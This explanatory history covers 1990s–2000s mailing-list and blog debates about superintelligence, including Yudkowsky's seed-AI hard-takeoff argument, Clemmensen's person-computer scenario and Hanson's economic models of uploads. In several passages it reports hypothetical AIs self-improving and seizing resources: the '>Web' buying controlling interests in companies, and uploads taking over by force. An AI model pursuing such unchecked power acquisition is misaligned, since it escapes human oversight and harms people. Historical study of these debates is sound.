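# Early online debates about superintelligence and commercial AI before 2010

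## The mailing lists, their members and their terms

Between the early 1990s and 2009, a few hundred people argued by email, and later on blogs, about machines more intelligent than humans. They debated how soon such machines would come, how quickly the world would change afterwards, who would build them, and whether the builders should sell lesser AI programs along the way. Most of the arguing took place on the Extropians list, an email list that began in 1991, and on forums that grew out of it. Few participants worked in AI research. They were programmers, students, philosophers, an economist and some science-fiction writers. A handful later founded institutes and influenced the companies that now build AI.

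### Founding ideas and basic terms

The central idea was older than the lists. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, treats this as the first clear statement of the idea and quotes Good's conclusion that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

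Good's short argument gives a reason to think that each machine could design a better one, but it doesn't establish how fast they would improve. Improvement would slow greatly if each redesign were harder than the last and gained less, or keep accelerating if each gain made the next one easier. Much of what people later wrote on the lists was an attempt to settle which would happen.

Members of the mailing lists developed a vocabulary for discussing superintelligence. A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process I. J. Good described, in which each gain in a system's ability helps it make the next. A *seed AI* is a program designed to start this process by rewriting itself, though it is at first less able than a human. In a *hard takeoff*, ability rises from roughly human to far superhuman within hours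 to months, while in a *soft takeoff* this takes years to decades.

The word *singularity* reached the lists mainly through Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) began as a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored that March. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He named four ways it could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large computer networks and their users might do so together. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on hardware's steady improvement.

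That trend was Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. The law is usually stated loosely as computing power doubling every eighteen months to two years. At that rate, computing power grows roughly 33,000-fold to a million-fold in thirty years, while the world economy, which by Bostrom's figure doubles about every fifteen years, grows fourfold. Forecasters could use the hardware trend to estimate when a computer might match the raw processing power of a brain, but not when anyone would know what program to run on it.

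An *upload*, a working copy of a particular human brain run on a computer, offered an alternative to writing an intelligent program. In Bostrom's description, researchers would first scan the brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it through powerful microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, add models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the whole structure on a very fast computer. This would require good scanning, good models of neurons and enough hardware, but no theory of intelligence. Transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology) disagreed about whether the person would survive the procedure or only leave a copy behind.

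On the lists, *nanotechnology* had a narrower meaning than it does in industry. It meant building objects atom by atom with molecular machines, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, maintained that such non-biological assemblers were impossible. In 2005 Bostrom held that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, though he conceded that little of the billions then going into nanotechnology research had to do with Drexler's project. Whether such assemblers were possible mattered a good deal to the argument about AI, because a superintelligence that could build whatever it designed would change the world much faster than one that had to wait for human factories.

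People who distrusted AI, or expected it to arrive late, often preferred *intelligence amplification*, which meant raising human ability with drugs, surgery, genetic modification or computers. Two other terms came out of the disputes. *Friendly AI* is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals stay good for humans as it improves itself. A *singleton*, in Bostrom's usage, is a world with a single decision-making power at the top.

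The word "singularity" never had one settled meaning. In a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, John von Neumann used it for a point in history beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge tied it to the arrival of greater-than-human minds. By 2005, according to Bostrom, many people used it more specifically for a self-improving AI that brings radical change within a very short time. The core idea is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the changes that follow, but two people on a list could both accept "the singularity" and disagree about nearly everything else.

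### From the Extropians to Overcoming Bias

Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to Los Angeles, and his fellow student Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They printed fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a critical portrait by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had briefly belonged to the Extropian email list. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth, order and the overcoming of limits. The email list started in 1991, and in 1992 More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the nonprofit that hosted it. The Institute held its first conference in 1994.

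The Institute was small. McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London newspaper the *Observer*. The Institute's office was a room upstairs in More's apartment. The sociologist James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, counts thousands of subscribers, but his total covers a decade and includes regional and topical offshoots. In the mid-1990s new subscribers could read for thirty days and then had to pay an annual fee. Goertzel, who didn't pay, knew of no other list that did this.

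Superintelligence was one of many subjects there. Members also wrote about living longer, cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival), space, private law and smart drugs. By 1999 this breadth had begun to annoy those who wanted to build something. Yudkowsky, then nineteen and without a degree, opened a second list for people who wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gives three repeated complaints about the older list: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts.

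The new list was open only to people Yudkowsky approved. He especially wanted members with money, since the pool of candidates was "oversupplied with brains", and he expected to relax the standard of dedication for any millionaire with a slight interest. One of the first posts he planned was on the commercial potential of AI projects. Four days after the announcement, in *Singularitarians policy* (1999), he denied that the list was only for the rich. Students, volunteers and researchers could also join, as long as the quality stayed high enough for people whose time was valuable.

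The charter also excluded philosophy, ethics, morality and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could appeal to an ethical principle only briefly, and only against a specific proposal for immediate action. They could discuss how to fund and build a superintelligence, but had to take the question of whether anyone should build one back to the Extropians.

This list almost certainly launched on Sunday 11 April 1999, although its charter says "Sunday, March 11th" and some chronologies therefore date it to March. Yudkowsky announced the list on Monday 5 April and asked people not to post before the 11th.

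SL4 came next, with its first message on 6 February 2000, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That was a few months before Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how much ideas about the future unsettle people, and the list was for those who already took superintelligence seriously. According to SL4's chat page, its chat room was only "sometimes newbie-friendly", and a helpful stranger there might think the singularity "is a kind of fish". The room shared a machine with the Extropy Institute's chat rooms, and many of the same people used both, though the rules changed from one forum to the next.

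The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) attracted a different set of people. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded it in early 1998 according to Bostrom, or in 1997 according to Hughes. They wanted it to welcome transhumanists of any political view and to have a more academic tone. Its founding declaration explicitly warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology might drive intelligent life extinct. Hughes reports that members of the Extropians list generally dismissed such dangers as easy to fix or worth risking. He was a WTA officer and a democratic socialist, so he was not a neutral observer, but the contrast is relevant to the later disputes about safety.

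In the early 2000s Goertzel started a list on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle problems of any kind, where members tended to discuss how to design the programs. The last forum of the period was the blog Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky became its other main author, and in February 2009 he used his posts there to start a new site, LessWrong. Blog authors chose the question and wrote at essay length, and readers commented underneath, which suited long, planned debates much better than email had.

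### How an email list shaped argument

A member of a mailing list sent a message to one address, and a program forwarded it to every subscriber. Anyone could reply, and replies also went to everyone. On an unmoderated list, no editor read posts before they went out, and readers could not vote to make good posts more prominent.

List members usually replied by quoting the earlier message, which the mail program marked with a ">" in front of each line, and writing their answers beneath or between the lines. When an editor from *Wired* magazine asked the Extropians why the promised future had not arrived, Lorrey (1999), in *Re: Question from Wired magazine*, pasted in the question and answered below it. Quoting made it hard to misstate an opponent, because the original words were in the reply. But answering line by line also split an argument into small disputes over single sentences, and the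 claim that connected them could easily go unanswered.

Threads also changed topic. Only the subject line tied messages together for a reader, and members renamed it as the discussion moved on. The subject line of Owen's *Re: Wired Article (was: META: Ideas link broken!)* (1999) shows that the thread began with a faulty link and ended up on press coverage of the Extropians.

The rules in Yudkowsky's charter for the Singularitarians suggest that people were bothered by mailing-list disputes that ran for many rounds and in which silence looked like defeat. A member could post an article, someone could respond and the author could respond to that, but the exchange then had to stop. Anyone who wanted to go on had to move to the Extropians list or write a counter-article of equal quality, at least a week after the first. A special tag marked objections to a "rational error", and Yudkowsky encouraged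 third parties to declare which side was right, so that the correct party could drop the argument without appearing to concede. Members who wanted to know who had "won" could call a vote.

Goertzel had a different complaint, which came from telling the Extropians sometime in the mid-1990s that compassion was an ethical universal and that not all human dealings are economic. He got some abuse and some refutations in the spirit of Ayn Rand, the novelist of rational self-interest, and then the members returned to their earlier discussion. Bostrom remembered the list more fondly. He called the quality of transhumanist postings varied ("putting it mildly") but thought the best conversations were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals. Both men had belonged to the circle they described, and their accounts are compatible, since a list could discuss the consequences of uploading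 very well and still deal poorly with any question that touched its members' politics.

### The participants

The Extropians leaned libertarian. McClellan met programmers, philosophy graduates and scientists who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air, and More told him that owners would have a reason to stop pollution. Hughes reports a poll of the Extropians from February and March 2002 in which 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or anarchist. More than 80 per cent were men and more than half were under thirty. Hughes writes that some women had left because of an adolescent and "hyper-masculine" style of argument. Asked when the next great upheaval in human affairs would come, respondents to the poll gave an average answer of 2017, and only 21 per cent expected no such event.

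The WTA, unlike the Extropians, had a libertarian minority. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, a post answering the charge that the association was socialist, reported that 22 to 23 per cent of respondents to its 2003 and 2005 surveys were libertarians of various kinds and 14 to 17 per cent were socialists. The critic Jesse Reynolds (2008) reported in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that 90 per cent of respondents to a third survey were men and almost a third expected "abrupt, cataclysmic" social change by 2040. All of these polls counted whoever chose to answer, so the percentages are rough. The libertarian majority among the Extropians is large enough to hold despite this, and it helps to explain why proposals for state control of AI were poorly received there.

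The table lists the twelve people who matter most for the arguments that follow, their work during the period, and the view or question each brought.

| Name | Occupation at the time | Main forums | Position in a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | Academic and science-fiction writer | Extropians (as a guest in 1998) | Superhuman minds within thirty years |
| Max More | Philosopher, head of the Extropy Institute | Extropians | Free people and technology can overcome human limits |
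| Robin Hanson | Economist, at George Mason University from 1999 | Extropians, Overcoming Bias | Growth may speed up greatly and still obey economics |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Independent writer, then Singularity Institute researcher | Extropians, Singularitarians, SL4, Overcoming Bias | A seed AI could take off suddenly |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, at Yale and later Oxford | Extropians, WTA, Overcoming Bias | Superintelligence is plausible this century and carries grave risks |
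| Hal Finney | Programmer and cryptographer | Extropians, Overcoming Bias | Must posthumans be beyond human understanding? |
| Anders Sandberg | Neuroscience student in Sweden, later a researcher at Oxford | Extropians, WTA, Overcoming Bias | Transhumanist aims fit many political systems |
| Damien Broderick | Australian science-fiction writer | Extropians | Automation will call for a guaranteed income |
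| Wei Dai | Programmer and cryptographer | Extropians, SL4 | Tested the assumptions behind Friendly AI |
| Ben Goertzel | AI researcher and company founder | SL4, AGI, briefly Extropians | A small company can build general AI |
| Bill Hibbard | Computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin | SL4, AGI | Governments should regulate superintelligent machines |
| James Hughes | Sociologist at Trinity College, WTA officer | WTA, Extropians | Democratic control and wide access |

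### What survives of the record

Wei Dai hosts web copies of the old Extropians archive and the SL4 site. The Extropians archive holds roughly 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors. In 2026 a volunteer put a searchable version online and combined it with the archive of extropy-chat, the list that replaced the original after technical trouble. Together they hold about 256,000 messages from some twenty years.

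The largest gap is the first five years. Subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private, though the public copy includes messages from 1996 and 1997. For the missing years, a historian has the magazine, some press reports and people's memories. Another gap, of about a year and a half, separates the old archive from the new list. Most of the web links in the old posts are dead. Under the Singularitarians' charter, members were to treat every post as semi-confidential unless its author marked it public. The charter is easy to find today because Yudkowsky also sent it to the Extropians.

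The lists of notable Extropians that often appear in encyclopedias and magazine articles are weak evidence of who argued about what. They favour people who were already famous or became so later, and they don't separate subscribers from conference speakers and sympathisers. Goertzel's list of well-known people behind the movement names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Drexler, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. None of the four appears in the fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that Hanson selected from a long dispute about Vinge's singularity that September. Hanson wrote four of the posts, Finney, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Damien Sullivan wrote two each, and Broderick, Michael Lorrey and Mitchell Porter wrote one each. The posts come from a single thread, and Hanson was one of the disputants, but they show that Sullivan, Lorrey and Porter, who seldom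 appear in later histories, took part in the argument.

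## The case for a sudden takeoff

In a comment on Vinge's singularity, Max More wrote that he had no doubt human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent minds. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and so could have an answer. He began listing the relevant properties of a self-improving program and realised that the list needed its own page, which became *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky (1998) announced the page to the Extropians on 7 September in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, when it was 210 kilobytes long and about half complete.

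About an hour later, in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky posted extracts from his answer to More. The full answer is in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), an essay on his website.

### A program that works on itself

People can't inspect or rewrite the wiring of their own brains, but a program that understood programming could read its own source code, find improvements and make them. Yudkowsky expected such a seed AI to be unusually good at this work. The visual cortex lets people rotate a shape in their heads without knowing any geometry, but they have no equivalent for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind person drawing a picture pixel by pixel. An AI could have a "codic cortex", his term for a module that perceives code directly. It would also calculate at machine speed, which he illustrated by imagining the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the IBM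 computer that beat him in 1997. The merged player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second to search a million moves, and then know the answer. So a program with every human ability would already be well past human level as a programmer, and More's human-level AI would be a stage it passed through quickly.

Yudkowsky described the path to takeoff using three quantities. *Power* is raw computing capacity. *Efficiency* is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power. *Intelligence* depends on the other two, and it also increases efficiency, because a more intelligent program can better optimise its own code. Power is roughly fixed over days or weeks, since new hardware takes months to arrive, so any rapid improvement has to come from efficiency and intelligence raising each other.

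Whether intelligence and efficiency keep raising each other depends on a ratio. Intelligence i depends on efficiency e and power p, so i = F(e, p), while efficiency depends on intelligence, so e = G(i). If intelligence rises a little, efficiency rises by G′(i) times that amount, and intelligence then rises again by ∂F/∂e times the rise in efficiency. Each gain in intelligence is therefore r times the one before, where r = ∂F/∂e × G′(i). The process continues if r is 1 or more, but the gains shrink and it stops if r stays below 1 by some margin. Yudkowsky put this less formally, saying that an AI has "bottlenecked" when efficiency stops rising much with intelligence. The Transcend Point was his name for the point at which each increment sustains the next.

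He gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how much depends on r. Two programs start with an ability of 100, and each finds a first improvement that adds 10. After that, each gain is half the previous one in the first program and a fifth larger than the previous one in the second.

| Rounds of improvement | Ability if r = 0.5 | Ability if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 122 |
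| 3 | 117.5 | 136 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 174 |
| 10 | 120.0 | 360 |
| 20 | 120.0 | 1,967 |

After one round, nobody could tell the two programs apart, but the first never gets beyond 120, however long it runs. The table doesn't show how long a round takes. If each round took a year, the second program would take a decade to rise from 100 to 360, which would not be a sudden takeoff. The argument therefore depends on short rounds as well as a high ratio. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because the program would run at machine speed and wouldn't have to wait for anybody else.

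### The architectural bottleneck

In practice r would change as the program developed, and Yudkowsky expected it to be low for a long time. An optimising compiler shows why. It translates source code into machine instructions that run faster than an ordinary compiler's would. Given its own source code, it produces a faster copy of itself. But the copy produces the same output, only sooner, so a second pass gains nothing.

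A program can escape this only if it can design new abilities as well as tune the ones it has. To do that, it has to understand its own architecture, meaning how its parts fit together and what each is for. Yudkowsky expected AI to stall at this stage. He cited as a precedent EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that applied rules of thumb to many subjects, including how to improve those rules. Its acknowledged weakness was that it couldn't program itself to handle new subjects.

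He expected "a sharp snap upwards" past that barrier. It would begin below human intelligence, go rapidly past it, and stop only at a level sufficient for what he called rapid infrastructure, such as nanotechnology. The AI could then build itself better computers, which would add computing power to the loop. But he said he was guessing that architecture was the last bottleneck.

The size of the snap also depended on how much hardware the first seed AI had. Yudkowsky described two cases. In one, the first design is so inefficient that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it has made itself as efficient as a brain, it needs only 1 per cent of the machine to maintain its old level of intelligence and can use the rest to become smarter. In the other case, human programmers do better than nature and get human-equivalent ability from a tenth of the brain's power.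 That AI has no spare capacity, so it might stay at human level for years, through two or three further doublings of hardware. He put the upper limit at ten years.

A worse first design therefore leads to a more abrupt takeoff. The second case is also closer to More's position than Yudkowsky's summary is, since an AI that spends up to ten years at human level gives everyone else time to react. Yudkowsky made a bolder prediction in the posts by Finney and colleagues, where he put the singularity between one hour and one year after the first AI with transhuman scientific and technical ability.

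The shorter end of that range depended on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky claimed only an amateur's knowledge of the field and took Drexler's word for what the technology could do. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined a transhuman AI with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine. He expected it to reach full molecular manufacturing in a couple of days, taking at least a couple of hours and at most a couple of weeks, and added that he "could be totally off base". Even if his argument about software was right, the resulting AI might still have to wait for the manufacturing technology it needed.

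### Why it might stop at human level

Yudkowsky offered an argument for More's side. All humans operate at much the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence but could also mark a universal bottleneck. If every other intelligent being has halted at that level, it is a reasonable guess for where AIs would halt too. He admitted that one of his own principles supported this. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, had announced a guide to raising human intelligence based on the rule that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, because evolution would already have made any simple change worth having.

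He answered that the brain doesn't improve itself the way a seed AI would. Genes produce a wiring process that builds the brain, but the resulting intelligence can't redesign the wiring. There is therefore no loop, and the level at which human brains settled is little evidence of where a loop would settle. He added that evolution stopped enlarging the brain because extra neurons require more food, of which the brain already uses about a fifth. An AI with a computer to itself doesn't have that constraint.

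The first half of this argument is convincing because it removes the reason for expecting a halt at exactly the human level. But it doesn't show that r exceeds 1 there, and Yudkowsky had weaker evidence for that. He believed that giving more neurons to one mental module noticeably improves it, but said he had "personally witnessed" this and that it was hard to prove. In *The Plan to Singularity* he argued that Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans, are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability should jump sharply around human level. The example is a joke, but its serious point is that a fairly small biological change may have made a large difference to what a species could do. That would be only one jump, though, and a runaway process needs each jump to cause another.

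### Why machines would outrun enhanced people

Many Extropians would have preferred to become superintelligent themselves. Hal Finney pointed out in the 1998 thread that the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seemed to come from linked human minds rather than AI. Yudkowsky agreed, and thought Vinge had good literary reasons for this choice, because intelligence amplification is slow enough to write stories about.

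Yudkowsky called human genetic engineering slow because its feedback has two stages. Improved people have to invent a better technology for improving people, and then somebody has to apply it to a brain, whereas a seed AI improves itself directly. In his notation, human genetic engineering is "A" improved by "B" improved by "A", while a seed AI is "C" improved by "C".

The stages are also long. Yudkowsky, who had written guides to enhancement by neurosurgery, reported that the methods needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be really effective. A child altered in infancy would take about twenty years to become a researcher who could improve the method. Even if each generation gained more than the last, so that r was well above 1, ten rounds would take about two centuries.

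In a post of 10 September 1998, Yudkowsky predicted that the first neurologically enhanced people would build AIs rather than go on enhancing themselves, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. Vinge partly agreed about how fast the two routes would move. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff with AI and accepted that amplifying human intelligence might develop slowly. But he thought amplification might become explosive once it had begun, and that it could emerge unnoticed from seemingly unrelated research.

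The comparison is strongest against surgery and genetics, but people also think with computers and software, which they can improve far faster than their own brains. Another list member had based a takeoff scenario on this two years before Yudkowsky's posts.

### Clemmensen's person and computer

Dan Clemmensen expected the first superintelligence to be a person and a computer working together. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) defined intelligence as "technical creativity" and set the threshold for superintelligence modestly above the creativity of the most intelligent human. The person would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store and retrieve information, calculate, search for correlations and present the results.

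This plan was appealing because it didn't require anyone to discover how thinking works. Clemmensen was an outsider to AI research, which seemed to him almost entirely academic and full of major gaps. Collaboration tools, by contrast, were useful immediately and could be improved gradually. He thought the hardware of 1996 was probably good enough. The computer would display information as a moving three-dimensional scene, as in a flight simulator or the game *Doom*, and the user would respond with a joystick and a microphone. Only the software was missing, and he thought better programming tools were the most cost-effective way to bring the date nearer.

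The partnership would use those tools to rewrite the software in its computer half, which would make it more creative and so better at the next rewrite. Clemmensen divided the growth that followed into phases:

1. The entity, which he named the ">Web", optimises its software until it makes full use of every computer it can reach, probably the whole internet. This takes a few hours at most.
2. It buys controlling interests in suitable companies, sends them designs for automated machine tools and orders more computers. An intelligence of human level would need between a few days and three weeks for this, and the >Web perhaps only hours.
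3. It builds nanotechnology, after which its growth is beyond human comprehension.

The second phase is the least defended. Clemmensen offered no evidence that companies could change hands, retool and deliver new kinds of machinery within three weeks, and cutting metal takes time however intelligent the customer is. The first phase also has a difficulty, because the human half of the entity doesn't get faster. If the person's decisions take half the time, an infinitely fast computer only doubles the entity's speed, and if they take a tenth of the time, it makes the entity ten times faster. To go further, the entity would have to hand the person's share of the work to the machine.

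In a post of May 1998, Clemmensen wrote that the superintelligence might choose to decouple from its human component. He still saw almost no chance that the first superintelligence would be an AI with no human part, but he now thought that a small group, such as a laboratory team, could start the process. He also conceded that his choice of an instantaneous takeoff was easy to attack, and that starting from Vinge's word "singularity" had probably biased him. He now preferred the comparison with a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point until someone drops in a seed crystal and then solidifies all at once. In this comparison, the liquid was the internet's idle computing power, and the crystal was software that nobody had written yet.

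Damien Sullivan pointed out in September 1998 that engineers were already inside a loop of this kind. They used each generation of chips to design the next, and couldn't have built the current ones otherwise. He expected computers to take over more of the work, but saw no reason why the result should become explosive instead of remaining merely exponential. Clemmensen would have to answer that some threshold lay ahead, and he asserts one in his paper without giving a way to find it.

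Yudkowsky preferred pure AI, but he took an idea from Clemmensen. *The Plan to Singularity* credits Clemmensen with the "self-optimizing compiler", a program that understands code well enough to translate and optimise any program, including itself. Yudkowsky considered it a necessary step towards seed AI, and expected it to tune an existing design superbly but not to invent a new one.

### Big wins and small insights

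Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps partly because of how he thought AI had progressed until then. He saw "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", and named five wins: the speech-recognition system HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and EURISKO. If a few ideas had produced most of the progress, a program that found the next one might improve suddenly.

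Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson considered this plainly false and concluded that progress must depend on many small insights that take years of reading and experience to collect. Hanson added that Lenat himself had drawn this lesson from EURISKO. Lenat decided that researchers had already found most of the big insights and went on to Cyc, a project to give a computer an enormous stock of small everyday facts.

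Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day and did write the page, giving each of his five ideas about a sentence. He compared them to general relativity, whose central idea fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. He also wrote that "Lenat's wrong", arguing that Cyc had failed all its major goals and that Lenat had therefore succeeded with a big insight and then failed with many small ones.

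The relativity example shows that an insight can be short to state but hard to acquire, which weakens Hanson's test. But Yudkowsky also described relativity as an insight into a structure made up largely of small insights, and a newcomer spends years learning that structure. An AI that must build a similar structure before its next big idea will not leap often. EURISKO, the closest thing to a working example of self-improvement, doesn't settle the question either. Its gains ran out, which Yudkowsky attributed to a missing ability and Lenat to missing knowledge.

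The same doubt returned when Yudkowsky (2000) released the essay's second version in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Finney objected that a coding module could do little beyond local tidying, which existing tools already did, because anything more required a deep understanding of what the code was for. Dan Fabulich (2000) replied in *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that the module would do only part of the work and the rest of the mind would supply the purpose. That is a fair reading of the design, but it means the codic cortex can't start the process, because the AI needs general understanding first.

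Yudkowsky regarded the dispute as critical. He wrote on 11 September that if his own version of the singularity failed for a reason such as "no big wins in intelligence", every other version would probably fail for the same reason. John Clark, another list member, disagreed. Even if progress took a billion small insights, he asked, what if the rate of discovery increased astronomically? A thousand researchers who each found one insight a day would need about 2,700 years to find a billion. If they worked a million times faster, they would need one day. Clark added that nanotechnology and perhaps quantum computers were other routes besides AI, and that only one route had to work.

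This defence is better than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't depend on how one reads the history of AI. But it assumes that insights come from thinking alone. An insight that depends on a month-long experiment still takes a month, however fast the experimenter thinks. The defence also assumes the increase in speed that Hanson wanted someone to justify. He replied that he would first have to hear Clark's analysis of why the rate of insight would rise so much. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Clark also argued that an AI would change fast because it could pass everything it learned directly to its successors. Hanson agreed that this suggested faster change, other things being equal, but replied that the remaining dispute was over how much faster, and whether other things would be equal.

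## Hanson's economic case for faster but ordinary growth

Hanson demanded arguments from people who predicted a sudden takeoff, but he also expected economic growth to become many times faster than it was in the 1990s. He did not assume that any machine would think better than a person. In his account, growth speeds up because workers stop being scarce. People take about twenty years to raise and train, while factories could build machine substitutes as fast as investors would pay for them.

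### Copied workers and falling wages

After nine years in AI research, Hanson had the impression that designing an intelligent program might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face. In his *Extropy* article *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered what would follow if computers became as powerful as brains long before anyone knew how to program them to be intelligent. The first machine intelligence might then come from uploading, which he compared to moving a program to a new machine without understanding it.

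The economic consequences come mainly from copying. A copy of an upload starts as a trained adult, so nobody has to raise or educate it. It needs only a computer to run on, perhaps a body, and someone to pay for them. Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist, but she will agree to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the money for its own brain and body and repay it from its earnings.

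Hanson gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose 10,000 contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and clients spend $1 billion a year on contract law whatever the price. Running an upload costs $20,000 a year, including loan payments. One upload considers a copy's life worthwhile at $30,000, so she keeps making copies until the wage falls to $30,000. Then a second upload, content with $22,000, undercuts her.

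| Stage | Wage | Contract lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Before uploads | $100,000 | 10,000 |
| The first upload copies herself | $30,000 | 33,000 |
| The second upload undercuts her | $22,000 | 45,000 |
| The running cost halves to $10,000 | $12,000 | 83,000 |

At the second stage, the legal profession has more than tripled in size, but a human lawyer who needs $40,000 to live on has to leave it, and most of the remaining lawyers are copies of one person.

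Hanson argued that wages would fall even if nearly all uploads refused to be copied, as long as the few who agreed were too numerous to form a cartel. Lenders would look for these few because they would be the most likely to repay. He therefore expected Darwinian selection to return as a strong force in human affairs, favouring uploads who valued life even when it was hard or short. He didn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because an upload who copied herself recklessly would eventually lose out to one who invested in skills, or in enough leisure to stay productive.

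He also named several things that would slow the process. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A million copies of one mind might lack the variety that creative work needs. Newcomers to most jobs learn mainly by working alongside colleagues, which takes time.

Joe Jenkins, a list member, doubted in 1998 that people would tolerate seeing thousands of copies of themselves, and thought that a rising suicide rate among the copies might turn the public against copying. Hanson replied that the first step is to find out what would happen without political intervention, and then to discuss which interventions are likely or desirable. That approach is sensible, but it means his result holds only if governments don't intervene. In 1994 he had already expected politicians to consider a ban. He argued that other countries would go ahead anyway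 and that hardware would keep getting cheaper, making the transition more sudden and more unequal when it came. He preferred to tax uploads and give the proceeds to the people who lost by the change.

Hanson thought total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so there could be enough to compensate everybody. Someone who owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lent to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to buy mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages or, if they couldn't do that, to save more.

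All of this requires uploads to keep paying their debts. Hanson asked what would happen if they took over by force, and compared it to short people killing all the tall people one night. Short people don't do this, partly because they have tall friends and partly because they can't be sure who would be next. So he wanted uploads to live, work and own property among ordinary people. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because short people aren't much faster or much more numerous than tall people, whereas elsewhere in the same article he described uploads 7 millimetres tall who think and move about 260 times faster than humans, with billions of them living in one high-rise building.

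### A growth model with machine workers

By September 1998 Hanson had a second reason to expect faster growth. The world economy seemed to have sped up abruptly several times before. He told the Extropians that this trend was the strongest case he had heard for "something like a 'singularity'", but that he would be more confident with a theory of what would cause the next jump. He thought the supply of workers limited how fast the economy could grow, and that uploads or AIs would remove that limit. On 30 September Hanson (1998) announced a formal model of the idea in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*.

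Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the resulting paper, starts from a standard equation for how much an economy produces:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

He splits labour into human and machine labour, L = H + U. People can consume what the economy produces or spend it on new capital, which gives a second equation:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

C is consumption, and a prime marks the amount added per year. The table defines the other symbols and gives the values in his main example.

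| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Y | World output per year | |
| A | General level of technology | Grows 1% a year |
| H | Human labour | Grows 1.5% a year |
| U | Labour by machines able to replace a person | Zero at first |
| K | All other capital, such as factories, roads and education | |
| M | Ordinary computers, which assist workers | |
| P | Price of a unit of computer, of either kind | Halves every two years |
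| α | Weight of labour | 0.25 |
| β | Weight of other capital | 0.5 |
| γ | Weight of ordinary computers | 0.02 |

The weights give the effect of each input. If labour rises by 1 per cent and nothing else changes, output rises by about 0.25 per cent. The three weights add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. Hanson chose these diminishing returns because without them growth could accelerate for reasons unrelated to machine intelligence.

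While machine workers cost too much to be worth buying, U is zero and the competitive wage is αY/H. Anything that raises output per person, as ordinary computers do, therefore raises wages. Economists call such inputs complements. A second office computer makes an hour of an accountant's time more valuable without replacing her.

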